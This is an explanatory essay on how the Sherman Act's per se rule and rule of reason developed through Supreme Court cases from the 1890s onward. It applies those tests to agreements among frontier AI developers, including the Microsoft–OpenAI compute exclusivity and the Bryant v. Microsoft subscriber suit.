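# Per Se Bans and the Rule of Reason: Judging Frontier AI Practices by the Sherman Act's Tests

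## The Sherman Act and the agreements AI developers make

Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, keeps companies from suppressing rivalry through private agreements or abuse of a dominant position. The core of federal antitrust law is still three statutes: the *Sherman Act* of 1890, and the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Their wording is general, so judges have had to decide which business agreements break the law. Over more than a century, they have come to condemn some kinds of agreement outright, under the per se rule, and to examine the rest one at a time, under the rule of reason.

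Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sign exclusive contracts for computing capacity and test one another's models for safety, and some people want them to agree to slow down. Nobody had such agreements in mind when judges separated per se bans from the rule of reason. Whether that distinction works well for these agreements depends on what a court has to find under each test.

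### Why only agreements count

Section 1 of the Sherman Act declares illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. Read literally, this would outlaw ordinary business, because every contract limits what someone can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, notes in its overview of the law that even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense. The Supreme Court has long taken "restraint of trade" to mean "undue restraint", and it repeated in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) that Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints.

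Before a judge considers reasonableness, the plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement. Courts treat "contract", "combination" and "conspiracy" as the same thing, according to Cross (2021) in *Antitrust Law*, a guide to Section 1 that the Federal Judicial Center published for federal judges. The Supreme Court explained in *Copperweld* (1984) that the law singles out agreements because they deprive the market of independent decision-makers and suddenly increase economic power in one direction. A chief executive who tells a subordinate what price to charge removes no independent decision-maker, and neither does a parent company that directs a subsidiary it wholly owns, so neither counts as an agreement under Section 1. By contrast, the 32 teams of the National Football League each owned their own logos and licensed them through a common company, which gave one clothing maker an exclusive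 licence. In *American Needle* (2010) the Court treated that licence as the joint act of 32 competitors. A useful check, which Cross takes from the leading antitrust treatise, is whether one party could have carried out the restraint without the other's consent.

Section 2 covers what a firm does alone and makes it a crime to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of trade, which roughly means winning or keeping monopoly power by shutting rivals out rather than by offering something better. It also covers conspiracies to monopolize. A firm that is far from a monopoly therefore has wide freedom when it acts alone. An AI developer that delays a release because its own tests alarmed its staff has done nothing that Section 1 covers. If it promises a rival that it will delay the release, there is an agreement, and a court can ask whether that agreement is reasonable.

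Rivals may also behave alike without promising each other anything, because each firm watches the others and reacts. Lawyers call this tacit agreement, a confusing name because it is lawful. To infer a real agreement from parallel behaviour, courts look for plus factors, such as conduct that would make no business sense for a firm acting alone. Attendance at the same trade meetings counts for little by itself. A small number of sellers is ambiguous evidence, as Cross notes from a Seventh Circuit case about text-message prices, because it makes both secret deals and innocent follow-the-leader behaviour easier. Frontier AI also has few sellers. If several developers all hold back a dangerous capability, they may have conspired, or each may have decided independently after reading the same test results.

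### Kinds of agreement

A horizontal agreement is one between competitors, such as two developers that sell rival models. A vertical agreement is one between firms at different stages of supply, such as a cloud provider and the AI developer that rents its machines. Courts are much warier of horizontal agreements, because customers lose a choice when competitors stop competing. A supplier and its customer have to agree on some terms to do business, and those terms may help their joint product compete with others. The Court wrote in *American Express* that typically only horizontal restraints are illegal per se, and that nearly every vertical restraint is judged under the rule of reason.

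Courts distinguish between naked and ancillary restraints in horizontal agreements. A naked restraint limits competition between rivals and serves no wider joint project, as when two sellers agree on a price and do nothing else together. An ancillary restraint is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, so courts judge it under the rule of reason. Sports teams, for example, cannot play each other unless they agree on how many players take the field. But a joint project justifies this treatment only for the restraints it reasonably needs. In *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court borrowed a lower court's comparison with McDonald's, whose franchisees may coordinate the launch of a new hamburger but do not thereby gain a right to agree on the wages of counter workers. Two AI developers that test each other's models have a joint project in the same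 sense, but it would not protect a side promise about prices.

### The two tests

The per se rule makes certain kinds of agreement illegal without proof of harm in the particular case, and the judge hears no justification. The FTC's examples are plain arrangements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. Cross's list of traditional per se subjects also includes output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to supply less, or to supply it later, than competition would produce. The rule exists because such agreements "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", so a full trial would nearly always end the same way. Because the rule will sometimes condemn a harmless agreement, the Court in *Alston* said that judges should not apply it until they have "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue" and can predict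 that the restraint would fail in almost every instance. If two developers agreed on a price per token (the unit of text that a language model processes and that developers charge for), the novelty of the product would not help them, because courts have long experience with price fixing. Judges have no such experience with joint pledges about dangerous capabilities.

Courts judge all other agreements by the rule of reason, the default test, which asks case by case whether an agreement harms competition on balance in its market. The judge considers the facts of the industry, the parties' power in it and the restraint's actual effects to separate agreements that hurt consumers from those that stimulate competition. The Supreme Court adopted the test in *Standard Oil* (1911). Its classic statement, in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918), made so many facts relevant that the scholar and later judge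 Frank Easterbrook complained, "When everything is relevant, nothing is dispositive." Courts have since organized the proof into three steps.

### The three steps

The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. The relevant market is the set of products and places that buyers treat as substitutes, and courts measure shares and effects within it. The plaintiff can offer direct proof of the effect, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality. It can instead offer indirect proof by showing that the defendant has market power, along with some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Market power is the ability to keep price above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing too many customers.

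*American Express* shows how much can depend on how a court defines the market. The card company's contracts forbade shops to encourage customers to use cards that cost the shops less. The trial judge treated services to merchants as a separate market, found that merchants' fees had gone up, and ruled for the government. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a card network sells one product, the transaction, to a shopper and a shop at the same time, and may charge the shop more in order to reward the shopper. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the price of the whole transaction had risen above the competitive level, that the number of transactions had fallen, or that competition had suffered in some other way. Card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013, and the plaintiffs lost at the first step. They had also argued that proof of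 higher fees made a market definition unnecessary. The majority answered that this works for agreements between competitors but not for vertical ones, which often pose no risk to competition unless the firm that imposes them has market power.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive justification, a reason why the agreement improves competition, such as lowering cost or making a new product possible. In *Alston* the defendant was the NCAA, the association of about 1,100 colleges that runs most American college sport, and the agreement was its cap on what colleges may give their athletes. It was hardly disputed that the caps held pay down and that the athletes had nowhere else to sell their labour. The NCAA replied that amateurism gives viewers something different from professional sport. Its evidence was thin, because its only economist on the question had studied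 no standard measure of consumer demand and had instead interviewed people connected with the NCAA, whom its own lawyers had picked. The trial judge accepted only that a bar on unlimited pay unrelated to education might help to keep the two products distinct.

At the third step the burden returns to the plaintiff, who must show that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit. The athletes did so for education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships, tutoring and paid internships, which viewers would not confuse with a professional's salary. The judge struck down the limits on those benefits and left the other limits in place, and the Supreme Court affirmed. The Court added that a defendant does not have to choose the least restrictive means available, because a skilled lawyer can imagine a milder version of almost any joint arrangement. It also said that the steps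 are not a "rote checklist".

The steps also don't settle what happens when an agreement does harm, does some good, and has no milder substitute. Cross describes the rule of reason as ultimately a weighing of the harm against the benefit. Judge Robert Bork, in a 1986 appeals decision about a moving company, thought that comparing the two as quantities would usually be "beyond judicial capabilities" and preferred to predict effects from market share and market structure. Few cases get far enough for the disagreement to matter. According to a brief by 65 professors that the Court cited in *Alston*, courts had decided 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, or 90%, on the ground that the plaintiff had failed at the first step. That count leaves out suits that settled, so it overstates how safe defendants are. Even so, a plaintiff who has to proceed under the rule of reason is at a large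 disadvantage compared with one who can invoke the per se rule.

The quick look, which falls between the two tests, is a shortened rule of reason for agreements whose harm to competition is obvious. The plaintiff need not define a market or prove market power, and the defendant must justify the agreement at once. The Supreme Court used it in *Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned NCAA rules restricting how colleges could televise their football games. Such limits on price and output would ordinarily be illegal per se, but a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among rivals, so the Court considered the NCAA's justifications before rejecting them. In *Alston* the NCAA asked the Court to use a quick look to approve its rules, and the Court refused. Quick approval is for agreements that plainly cannot harm competition, as in Bork's moving-company case, where the joint venture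 had at most about 6% of the market and firms with the other 94% would have taken up any business it dropped. Restraints between the obviously harmful and the obviously harmless, which the Court called the "great in-between", get the full rule of reason.

### Who can sue

The Justice Department can ask a court to stop a violation, and it alone can prosecute one as a crime. Section 1 sets maximum penalties of $100 million for a company and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, though the fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss. Prosecutors usually save criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but it reaches the same conduct through its own statute's ban on "unfair methods of competition." State attorneys general can sue in federal court for money on behalf of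 their residents under the U.S. Code's *Actions by State attorneys general*, and most states have their own antitrust laws.

Private plaintiffs are the fourth group. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured*, anyone with an injury to "business or property" from an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. A customer who overpaid by $1 million can collect $3 million. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an order that ends the practice. An agreement can violate Section 1 before anybody acts on it, Cross notes, but a private plaintiff who wants damages must, unlike the government, show that it caused an actual loss. This is easier for someone who overpaid and has a bill than for someone who says that rivals delayed a better product, because the second plaintiff has to estimate the value of something that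 never went on sale.

### The AI industry and its agreements

The AI industry has layers. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell specialised processors. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google fill data centres with them and rent out the capacity, which the industry calls compute. Developers use compute to train and run models, and applications such as chatbots and coding tools bring the models to users. Few of the largest companies operate in only one layer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini observed in January 2026 that the large established technology companies can both supply the infrastructure and build their own models and applications. Nvidia sells chips for OpenAI's computing, and in September 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in connection with that computing. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and also sells AI coding tools. In 2025 OpenAI's bid for the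 coding start-up Windsurf failed over concerns that Microsoft's investment agreements would give it access to Windsurf's technology. One company can be another's supplier, investor and rival, and a single contract between them can be vertical in one respect and horizontal in another.

Large technology and AI deals that secure inputs, infrastructure, distribution or data have drawn limited federal review and no federal enforcement, according to another law firm's survey, Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The FTC and the Justice Department did open an inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaborations among competitors, to replace the guidance from 2000. Private plaintiffs have been quicker to sue.

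The Sherman Act treats the agreements AI developers make in different ways. Exclusive deals for compute, or for distribution through another company's product, are mainly vertical, so the rule of reason applies and the outcome depends heavily on foreclosure, the share of a market's supply or customers that an exclusive contract closes to rivals. Shared safety testing is horizontal, but it is also a joint project, and it looks innocent as long as the testers do not exchange prices or product plans. Common release standards, under which rivals would hold a model back until it passed agreed checks, are harder to classify because they affect when customers get the product. An agreement to slow development has the form of an output restriction, a traditional per se category, but its supporters want it for safety and judges have almost no experience with similar agreements.

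## Standard Oil and Chicago Board of Trade: where the two tests come from

In an early case about railways, the Supreme Court read Section 1 to ban every agreement that restrained trade among the states, whether or not the restraint was reasonable. Problems with this reading led to the split between outright bans and case-by-case judgment.

### The railways and the literal reading

In March 1889 a group of competing railways west of the Missouri River formed an association to keep up "reasonable rates" for freight. A committee set the rates. A member that wanted to cut a rate had to give written notice before the monthly meeting, and the association could fine a member up to $100 for cheating. The government sued in 1892, and the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* in 1897.

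The companies argued that ordinary competition would ruin them. A railway line has no other use, they said, so its owner does better to carry goods for almost no profit than to leave the trains idle. Rivals would therefore underbid one another until they all went bankrupt, unless they could agree on fair rates. Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for a majority of five, conceded that this had force as a policy argument but rejected it because Congress had written "every contract", and the Court could not add the word "unreasonable".

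Peckham also doubted that anyone could say what a reasonable rate was. It might give shareholders a fair return on their investment, or on what the line would have cost if its builders had been honest, or it might be the cost of carriage plus a margin. Comparing one railway's rates with another's would be useless if both belonged to the combination. A shipper who had to prove that a rate was too high would usually give up, so in practice the companies would judge their own prices.

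Peckham saw an obvious flaw in the literal reading. Someone who sells a business often promises not to open a competing one nearby. The promise restrains trade, but it also makes the business easier to sell. Peckham suggested that the Act might not cover a promise that only accompanied a sale. In *Joint Traffic* (1898), another group of railways asked the Court to reconsider, and it refused. But in the same period the Court also said that a restraint had to have a direct and immediate effect on interstate commerce for the Act to cover it. So the rule already had exceptions, though nobody had yet explained what they had in common.

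### Standard Oil

The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, naming 71 companies and partnerships and seven men, including John D. Rockefeller. The evidence eventually filled 23 volumes. According to the government, Rockefeller's group had bought nearly all of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872 and then used its size to get railway rebates that its rivals could not. Within ten years it controlled the main pipelines and about 90% of the oil business. In 1882 the owners of some forty companies handed their shares to a trust, the arrangement that gave antitrust law its name, and its nine trustees ran the companies as one business. After Ohio's highest court declared the arrangement void in 1892, the owners eventually moved the shares into Standard Oil of New Jersey, which increased its capital from $10 million to $110 million.

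A federal circuit court ordered the company dissolved in 1909, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025), and Standard appealed. Every justice agreed that the company had broken the law. Chief Justice Edward White, who had written the dissent in the railway case, used *The Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. The United States* (1911) to change the test.

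The Act does not define "restraint of trade", so White argued that Congress must have meant the phrase as lawyers already understood it from the common law, the rules that English and American judges had built up case by case. By 1890, in White's account, the common law condemned only unreasonable restraints. He also argued that because the Act covers every conceivable business contract, applying it literally would destroy the right to make contracts at all. Judges therefore needed a standard for telling forbidden contracts from permitted ones, and White saw only one candidate, "the standard of reason". He thought Congress had written the Act broadly because it wanted to stop undue restraints achieved by "methods, whether old or new", which no list could cover.

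White's history also showed that a fixed ban can be wrong. English statutes once prohibited "engrossing" (roughly, buying up goods in bulk to resell them) and "forestalling" (roughly, buying goods on their way to market). Parliament repealed the bans in 1772 and 1844 because it had come to believe that these dealings helped trade. White concluded that lawmakers' and judges' views of which acts are harmful depend on the economic ideas of their time.

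White did not say that judges had to examine every agreement afresh. He explained the two railway decisions by saying that the nature of those contracts had created a "conclusive presumption" against them, which no general argument about their wisdom could overcome. Where the language of the railway opinions went further, he limited it. The per se rule grew from the idea of a conclusive presumption. Once judges have used reason to condemn a kind of agreement, they do not reopen the question for each new example.

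The new test made little difference in Standard Oil's case. The Court presumed from the union of so many companies that the owners meant to dominate the industry, and it treated their conduct as conclusive proof. They had taken over the means of transport and divided the country into sales districts, each reserved for one company in the group. The Court upheld the break-up but allowed six months for it instead of thirty days. White also noted that the separated companies could still make ordinary agreements with one another, such as one to join their pipelines into a continuous line.

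Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard was guilty but objected to the Court reading "unreasonable" into the Act. The Court had twice refused to do so, and Congress had known this for years without changing the law. Harlan therefore thought the Court was amending a statute that only Congress could amend. His practical objection, that the new test would be unpredictable, has lasted longer. He quoted a 1909 Senate committee report warning that a defence of reasonableness would produce as many rules as there were cases, courts and juries. An agreement that was legal in Ohio might be illegal in Wisconsin. Congress, he wrote, had given business "a simple, definite rule that all could understand", and he expected years of harassing lawsuits without it. He also asked why the Court needed the argument, since Standard lost under either reading.

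Harlan was right that the Court did not need a new test to decide the case, and largely right about the uncertainty it would create. His alternative of keeping the old rule was weaker, because that rule was simple only as long as judges made unexplained exceptions to it, as Peckham had for people who sell a business. White's approach at least required judges to explain their exceptions.

### The call rule

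White had announced a standard without saying how to apply it to an agreement that was neither plainly harmful nor plainly innocent. The Court tried to explain how in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918).

The Board of Trade was the exchange at the centre of the world's leading grain market, and it had about 1,600 members. They dealt in grain already in Chicago, grain for future delivery, and grain "to arrive", which was on its way to the city or would soon be shipped. The regular session ran from 9.30 in the morning until 1.15. The "Call", a public session of about half an hour for grain "to arrive", followed immediately. Members also bought such grain privately. Every afternoon they posted letters to hundreds of country dealers, offering to buy at a stated price if the dealer accepted by 9.30 the next morning.

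Until 1906 each member chose the price in his letters. Then the Board adopted the call rule, which tied the price to the final bid at the Call. If the last bid for wheat was 90 cents a bushel, any member who offered to buy wheat "to arrive" between the end of the Call and 9.30 the next morning had to offer exactly 90 cents. He could send as many letters as he liked. If he was willing to pay 92 cents, he had to bid that at the Call, in front of his competitors, or wait until 9.30 to offer it.

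The government sued in 1913. It proved that the rule existed and argued that powerful buyers had agreed on the price they would pay during an important part of each day. It did not try to show that prices had fallen or that less grain had reached Chicago. Its lawyers compared the members to meat packers who had agreed not to bid against one another for cattle, a practice the Court had already condemned. They also argued that if the rule was lawful in the afternoon, the same reasoning would allow it in the morning. The Board replied that it had wanted to shorten the working day and to end the control of four or five warehousemen over this part of the trade. The trial judge struck that explanation from the record and banned the rule.

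The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, in an opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. He wrote that the legality of an agreement could not depend on whether it restrained competition, because all trade agreements restrain: "To bind, to restrain, is of their very essence." The test was whether the restraint merely regulated competition, and perhaps promoted it, or whether it might suppress competition. To decide, a judge would normally have to consider how the particular trade worked, its condition before and after the restraint, the nature of the restraint, and its actual or likely effects. The restraint's history, the evil that the parties believed they were curing, their reason for choosing this remedy, and their purpose were also relevant. Good intentions would not save a harmful agreement, but knowing the parties' intentions could help a judge interpret the facts and predict the consequences.

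Brandeis found that the rule covered only a small part of the day and a small part of the grain, and that it had no noticeable effect on general prices. Farmers in almost every district could sell to another market, such as St Louis, Omaha or Minneapolis. The rule had also moved private bidding into a public session where everyone could see what grain was worth. More merchants took part, and country dealers could work on a smaller margin and pay farmers more.

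Brandeis lists factors but gives no rule for weighing them. He doesn't explain what a judge should do if the history looks innocent and the effect looks bad, or how much lost competition a better-informed market can excuse. This passage provoked Easterbrook's complaint about a test in which everything is relevant. Brandeis himself did not weigh the factors very carefully. He held that the trial judge had been wrong to exclude the evidence about history and purpose, yet he did not send the case back for a court to hear it. The government had also argued that nearly all the claimed benefits came from having a public Call, not from freezing the price afterward. Brandeis remarked that the freeze gave members a reason to attend, but he never considered whether a milder rule would have brought them in.

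The decision makes most sense as one about market power. The members could do little harm to farmers who had other buyers within reach. Later courts developed this idea by making market power part of the plaintiff's initial burden, and in *Professional Engineers* (1978) the Supreme Court limited the inquiry to effects on competition. Both changes gave an order to Brandeis's list of factors, which he had left unranked.

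### How the fixed prohibitions grew

The Court had approved the call rule even though it fixed a price, at least for one night at a time. This left open whether a cartel could defend its prices as reasonable. In *United States v. Trenton Potteries Co.* (1927), the makers and distributors of 82% of certain bathroom fixtures had agreed to sell at uniform prices, and the Court held that the fairness of those prices was no defence. Peckham had already worried about how courts could judge whether railway rates were reasonable. The Court added that a price that is reasonable on the day of the agreement may be unreasonable a year later, when costs have changed.

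*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) took the ban much further. The lead defendant was formed by a merger of two companies that the Court had separated from Standard Oil in 1911. According to Quimbee's case summary, the large oil companies of the Midwest paired themselves with independent refineries in 1935. When a refinery had gasoline to unload on the spot market (the market for immediate sale), its partner bought it at the going price. The companies didn't agree on a specific price, but their purchases took the cheapest gasoline, which had been holding prices down, off the market.

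The Court still called this price fixing. Any combination formed to raise, lower, fix, peg or stabilize a price, and having that effect, was illegal per se. The prices did not have to be uniform, and the group did not need the power to control the market. The companies also could not plead that they were curing competitive abuses, which was roughly what the railways had pleaded in 1897. Justice William Douglas distinguished the call rule on the ground that it was not aimed at controlling market prices and had not noticeably affected them. That was a fair description of the case, though under the new rule a price fixer's failure to move the market would not have been a defense.

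Other categories followed. In *Northern Pacific* (1958), the Court condemned per se a railway's practice of selling and leasing land on condition that the occupiers ship their goods on its line if its rates matched those of its rivals. The Court gave two reasons for having per se rules. They make the law more certain, as Harlan had argued, and they spare judges an "incredibly complicated and prolonged economic investigation" into an industry that is often fruitless.

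*Topco* (1972) is probably the furthest the per se rule ever reached. About 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains owned a company that bought goods for them and sold them under a shared brand. Each chain had its own territory for the brand. The chains said they needed these territories to compete with the national chains, which had their own brands. The Court ruled that competitors who divide territories break the law per se, and it declined to weigh lost competition between the members against increased competition with the national chains. The Court also explained that it puts a practice in a per se category only after "considerable experience with certain business relationships", and defendants have quoted that phrase ever since.

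### How they shrank

The Court's retreat from per se bans began with vertical agreements. Sylvania, a television maker with 1% or 2% of national sales, had limited the locations from which its dealers could sell, so that each had a reason to promote the brand. Its share later rose to about 5%. Such restrictions were illegal per se under a precedent only ten years old. In *Sylvania* (1977) the Court overruled that precedent, because limiting competition among one maker's dealers can make the maker a stronger competitor against other brands. *Leegin* (2007) concerned a maker of leather accessories that had cut off a shop for discounting. By five votes to four, the Court overruled the per se ban on minimum resale prices, which it had adopted in 1911, six weeks before *Standard Oil*.

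For agreements between competitors, the important case is *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (*BMI*, 1979). Composers own the right to perform their music in public, but a single composer cannot watch every radio station and nightclub in the country. ASCAP, a society with 22,000 members, and its rival BMI solved the problem with a blanket licence. For one fee, usually a percentage of its revenue, a broadcaster could play anything in the society's catalogue (three million compositions for ASCAP) as often as it liked. The television network CBS sued, arguing that thousands of competing composers had joined together to set a price. The appeals court agreed and held the licence illegal per se.

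The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White accepted that the composers had literally fixed a price, but so do two business partners when they decide what to charge, and that does not make a partnership a cartel. The Court asked whether the practice appeared to be one that would nearly always restrict competition, or one designed to make the market work better. Separate bargains among thousands of users and thousands of owners would have cost more than most of the music was worth. The licence also gave broadcasters immediate use of the whole catalogue without asking anyone first, which no single composer could sell. White described ASCAP as a separate seller of its own product, with the individual songs as "raw material", and someone had to set a price for that product.

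Two other facts helped the defendants. Composers kept the right to license their songs individually, so CBS could have dealt with them directly. ASCAP had also worked for decades under a court order that let a judge set a reasonable fee if the parties could not agree. The Supreme Court returned the case for judgment under the rule of reason without declaring the licence lawful, and in 1980 the appeals court upheld the licence because CBS had a real alternative.

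### What counts as experience

In *Alston*, the Court restated the principle behind these cases, that a per se ban must rest on long experience showing that the kind of agreement in question almost always does harm. Suppose judges have examined a hundred agreements of one kind and found that 97 did harm. A flat ban would wrongly forbid three, but it would save a hundred trials, some of which would have let a harmful agreement through. If only 60 did harm, the ban would wrongly forbid 40. Until judges have examined many agreements of a given kind, they don't know which of these situations they are in.

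One weakness of the principle is that once a category is illegal per se, judges stop hearing evidence about it, so courts learn nothing more about whether the ban was a mistake. The 1911 ban on minimum resale prices lasted 96 years, and it fell mainly because economists had worked out how such prices could help consumers. Courts also learn slowly under the rule of reason, because most cases end before a judge compares harm with benefit. "Experience" therefore has to include an economic account of why a practice does harm, as well as past verdicts. That account is very strong for price fixing, because rivals who agree on a price gain by charging customers more, and they need no joint project to do it.

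### Three agreements between AI developers

If the largest frontier developers agreed never to charge less than $2 for a million tokens, that would be price fixing, which is illegal per se. They could still compete above the floor, but under *Socony-Vacuum* an agreement can be price fixing even if prices aren't uniform. They might argue that they are losing money and that the floor pays for safety research, but the railways made a similar argument in 1897 and lost. It also wouldn't help them if $2 were a fair price today. The price of a given quality of model has tended to fall quickly, so a floor that hardly matters in January could be well above the competitive price by December.

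Small changes to the facts would change the answer. Developers count tokens differently, which makes their prices hard to compare. If they agreed only to publish prices in a common unit, and each still set its own price, a court would use the rule of reason. A court would also use it, under *Leegin*, if one developer required the cloud companies that resell its model to charge at least $2, because that agreement would be vertical. The $2 floor would be the same as in an agreement among rivals, but rival developers would have promised each other nothing and could still undercut it.

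An agreement between two developers to divide their customers, with one selling to hospitals and the other to banks, is also illegal per se. The closest precedent is *Palmer v. BRG* (1990), in which two companies ran bar examination courses in Georgia. One withdrew from the state and licensed its materials to the other, which promised not to compete elsewhere. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court condemned the arrangement without a full inquiry, even though it included a licence and a share of the revenue.

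The AI developers would probably say that each has trained its model for its own kind of customer. Each is free to specialize on its own, but a promise to stay out of the other's market improves neither model. The case is harder if they build a medical model together and then divide the buyers. Under *Topco*, even this division would probably be illegal per se. Judge Bork, in the moving-company case, thought that later decisions had superseded *Topco* on this point, and a court that followed him would ask whether the joint model needed the division. The developers would probably lose unless they could show that neither would have invested without it.

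The case is different if two developers pool their compute and data, train a model that neither could have trained alone, and sell it at one price through a company they both own. Like the composers in *BMI*, they have literally agreed on a price, but the model is a new product that cannot be sold without one. *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006) is an even closer precedent. Texaco and Shell had merged their refining and petrol sales in the western United States into a joint company, which charged one price for both brands. The Court held unanimously that the per se rule did not apply, because the price was that of a single firm selling its own products. The AI venture could still lose under the rule of reason, especially if the two developers had been each other's main competitor.

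Calling an arrangement "joint" does not by itself take it out of the per se rule. Suppose the two developers train nothing together and only set up a service that passes each question to one of their existing models and charges an agreed price. They could call this a package, as ASCAP did. But ASCAP's blanket licence was justified because it replaced thousands of separate bargains, whereas a customer can sign up with two AI developers in an afternoon. A court might still apply the rule of reason if each developer also kept selling its own model at its own price, but if they withdrew those separate offers, the service would look like little more than a price agreement.

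### Whether novelty is a defence

AI developers can make a serious argument that their practices belong under the rule of reason because they are new. In *BMI*, the Court gave weight to having "never examined a practice like this one before". A wrong ban may last for decades, as the one on resale price agreements did, and the threat of treble damages can stop a useful project before anyone learns whether it was harmful. In 2001, an appeals court refused to apply the per se rule to Microsoft's bundling of a web browser with Windows, saying that judges had too little experience of software platforms. The case also shows a drawback of such caution, since the government soon dropped the claim instead of trying it under the rule of reason.

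The argument is too broad if it covers everything an AI developer does, because every industry was new once and every cartel can find something unusual about its business. In *Maricopa* (1982), the defendants, doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, argued that courts had little antitrust experience with medicine. The Court answered that it did not have to justify the ban on price fixing again for each industry, since the relevant experience is with the restraint. White's remark about "methods, whether old or new" supports the same conclusion, because Congress did not want new methods to escape the Act.

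The second argument is generally better where the agreement removes a familiar part of competition, such as price or the choice between sellers. The public loses little from a ban on token price floors, and nobody needs to understand neural networks to see what such a floor does. The first argument is better where the restraint is unfamiliar or belongs to a real joint product, because the judge then has no good estimate of how often such agreements do harm, and a flat ban would be a guess.

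Some agreements are harder to classify, and judges have to look briefly at what the parties are actually doing before they choose a test. In a footnote to *BMI*, the Court warned that if this preliminary look became as burdensome as the rule of reason, judges might as well apply the rule of reason from the start. So if a court needs a long hearing just to understand a developer's agreement, the developer has probably escaped the per se rule, and the plaintiff has to define a market and prove harm in it.

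## Exclusive compute: Microsoft's cloud agreement with OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to rent its computing power from Microsoft alone. Microsoft was its biggest investor and later sold AI products that compete with ChatGPT. Eleven ChatGPT subscribers argue that the contract let Microsoft decide how much a rival could produce, which would make it an output restriction and illegal per se. Microsoft calls it a collaboration. To pick the right test, a judge has to look closely at the companies' promises to each other, which changed several times.

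### What the companies promised

The agreement contained two exclusivity terms. The compute term required OpenAI to run everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which could hold back OpenAI's output. The resale term barred other cloud companies from selling OpenAI's models to their customers, which mainly hurt Google and Amazon.

Journalists uncovered most of the early terms, and the subscribers' lawyers gathered the reports in Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025). In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment, much of it in credits for Azure, so OpenAI could in effect use Microsoft's machines for free. Google lost OpenAI, one of its largest cloud customers. Microsoft quietly invested another $2 billion, and in January 2023 the companies announced a far larger deal, reportedly $10 billion, under which Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.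 (An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model, for which they pay by the token.) In return Microsoft got 20% of OpenAI's revenue and the right to build OpenAI's technology into its own products, such as its Copilot assistant. The arrangement was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the contract defined as systems capable of earning OpenAI's earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion.

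Microsoft loosened the limit on compute in January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre project with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. From then on Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a more conventional company, Microsoft gave up that right. It received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API.

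That right ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's products will still normally ship first on Azure, as OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* explains, but OpenAI can now serve customers on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to the technology until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. These payments don't depend on OpenAI's technical progress, which removes the AGI clause, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out. Amazon had already announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but never went to court.

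| Period | Where OpenAI could get compute | Which clouds could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2025 | Azure, or elsewhere with Microsoft's consent | Azure |
| January to October 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Azure |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Anywhere | Azure, for the API |
| Since 27 April 2026 | Anywhere | Any |

### The subscribers' suit

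*Bryant v. Microsoft* began on 13 October 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs, who pay or used to pay about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, sued Microsoft but not OpenAI. They want treble damages and an order that could include "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

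Their theory starts with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when demand for it grew faster than OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI could not rent from anyone else, and Microsoft, which was preparing Copilot, refused to supply enough. So OpenAI charged developers more per token than it otherwise would have. It also gave subscribers less for their $20, with slower answers, tighter limits and late features. Bathaee Dunne compare this to "shrinkflation", which means selling less of a product at the same price.

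The plaintiffs have decent evidence that OpenAI was short of compute. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a lack of capacity for product delays, including that of a feature that would let ChatGPT's voice mode see through a phone's camera. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and Altman again cited a shortage of chips. A month later the company limited how many images people could generate. The plaintiffs must also show that Microsoft caused the shortage and that the contract made it possible.

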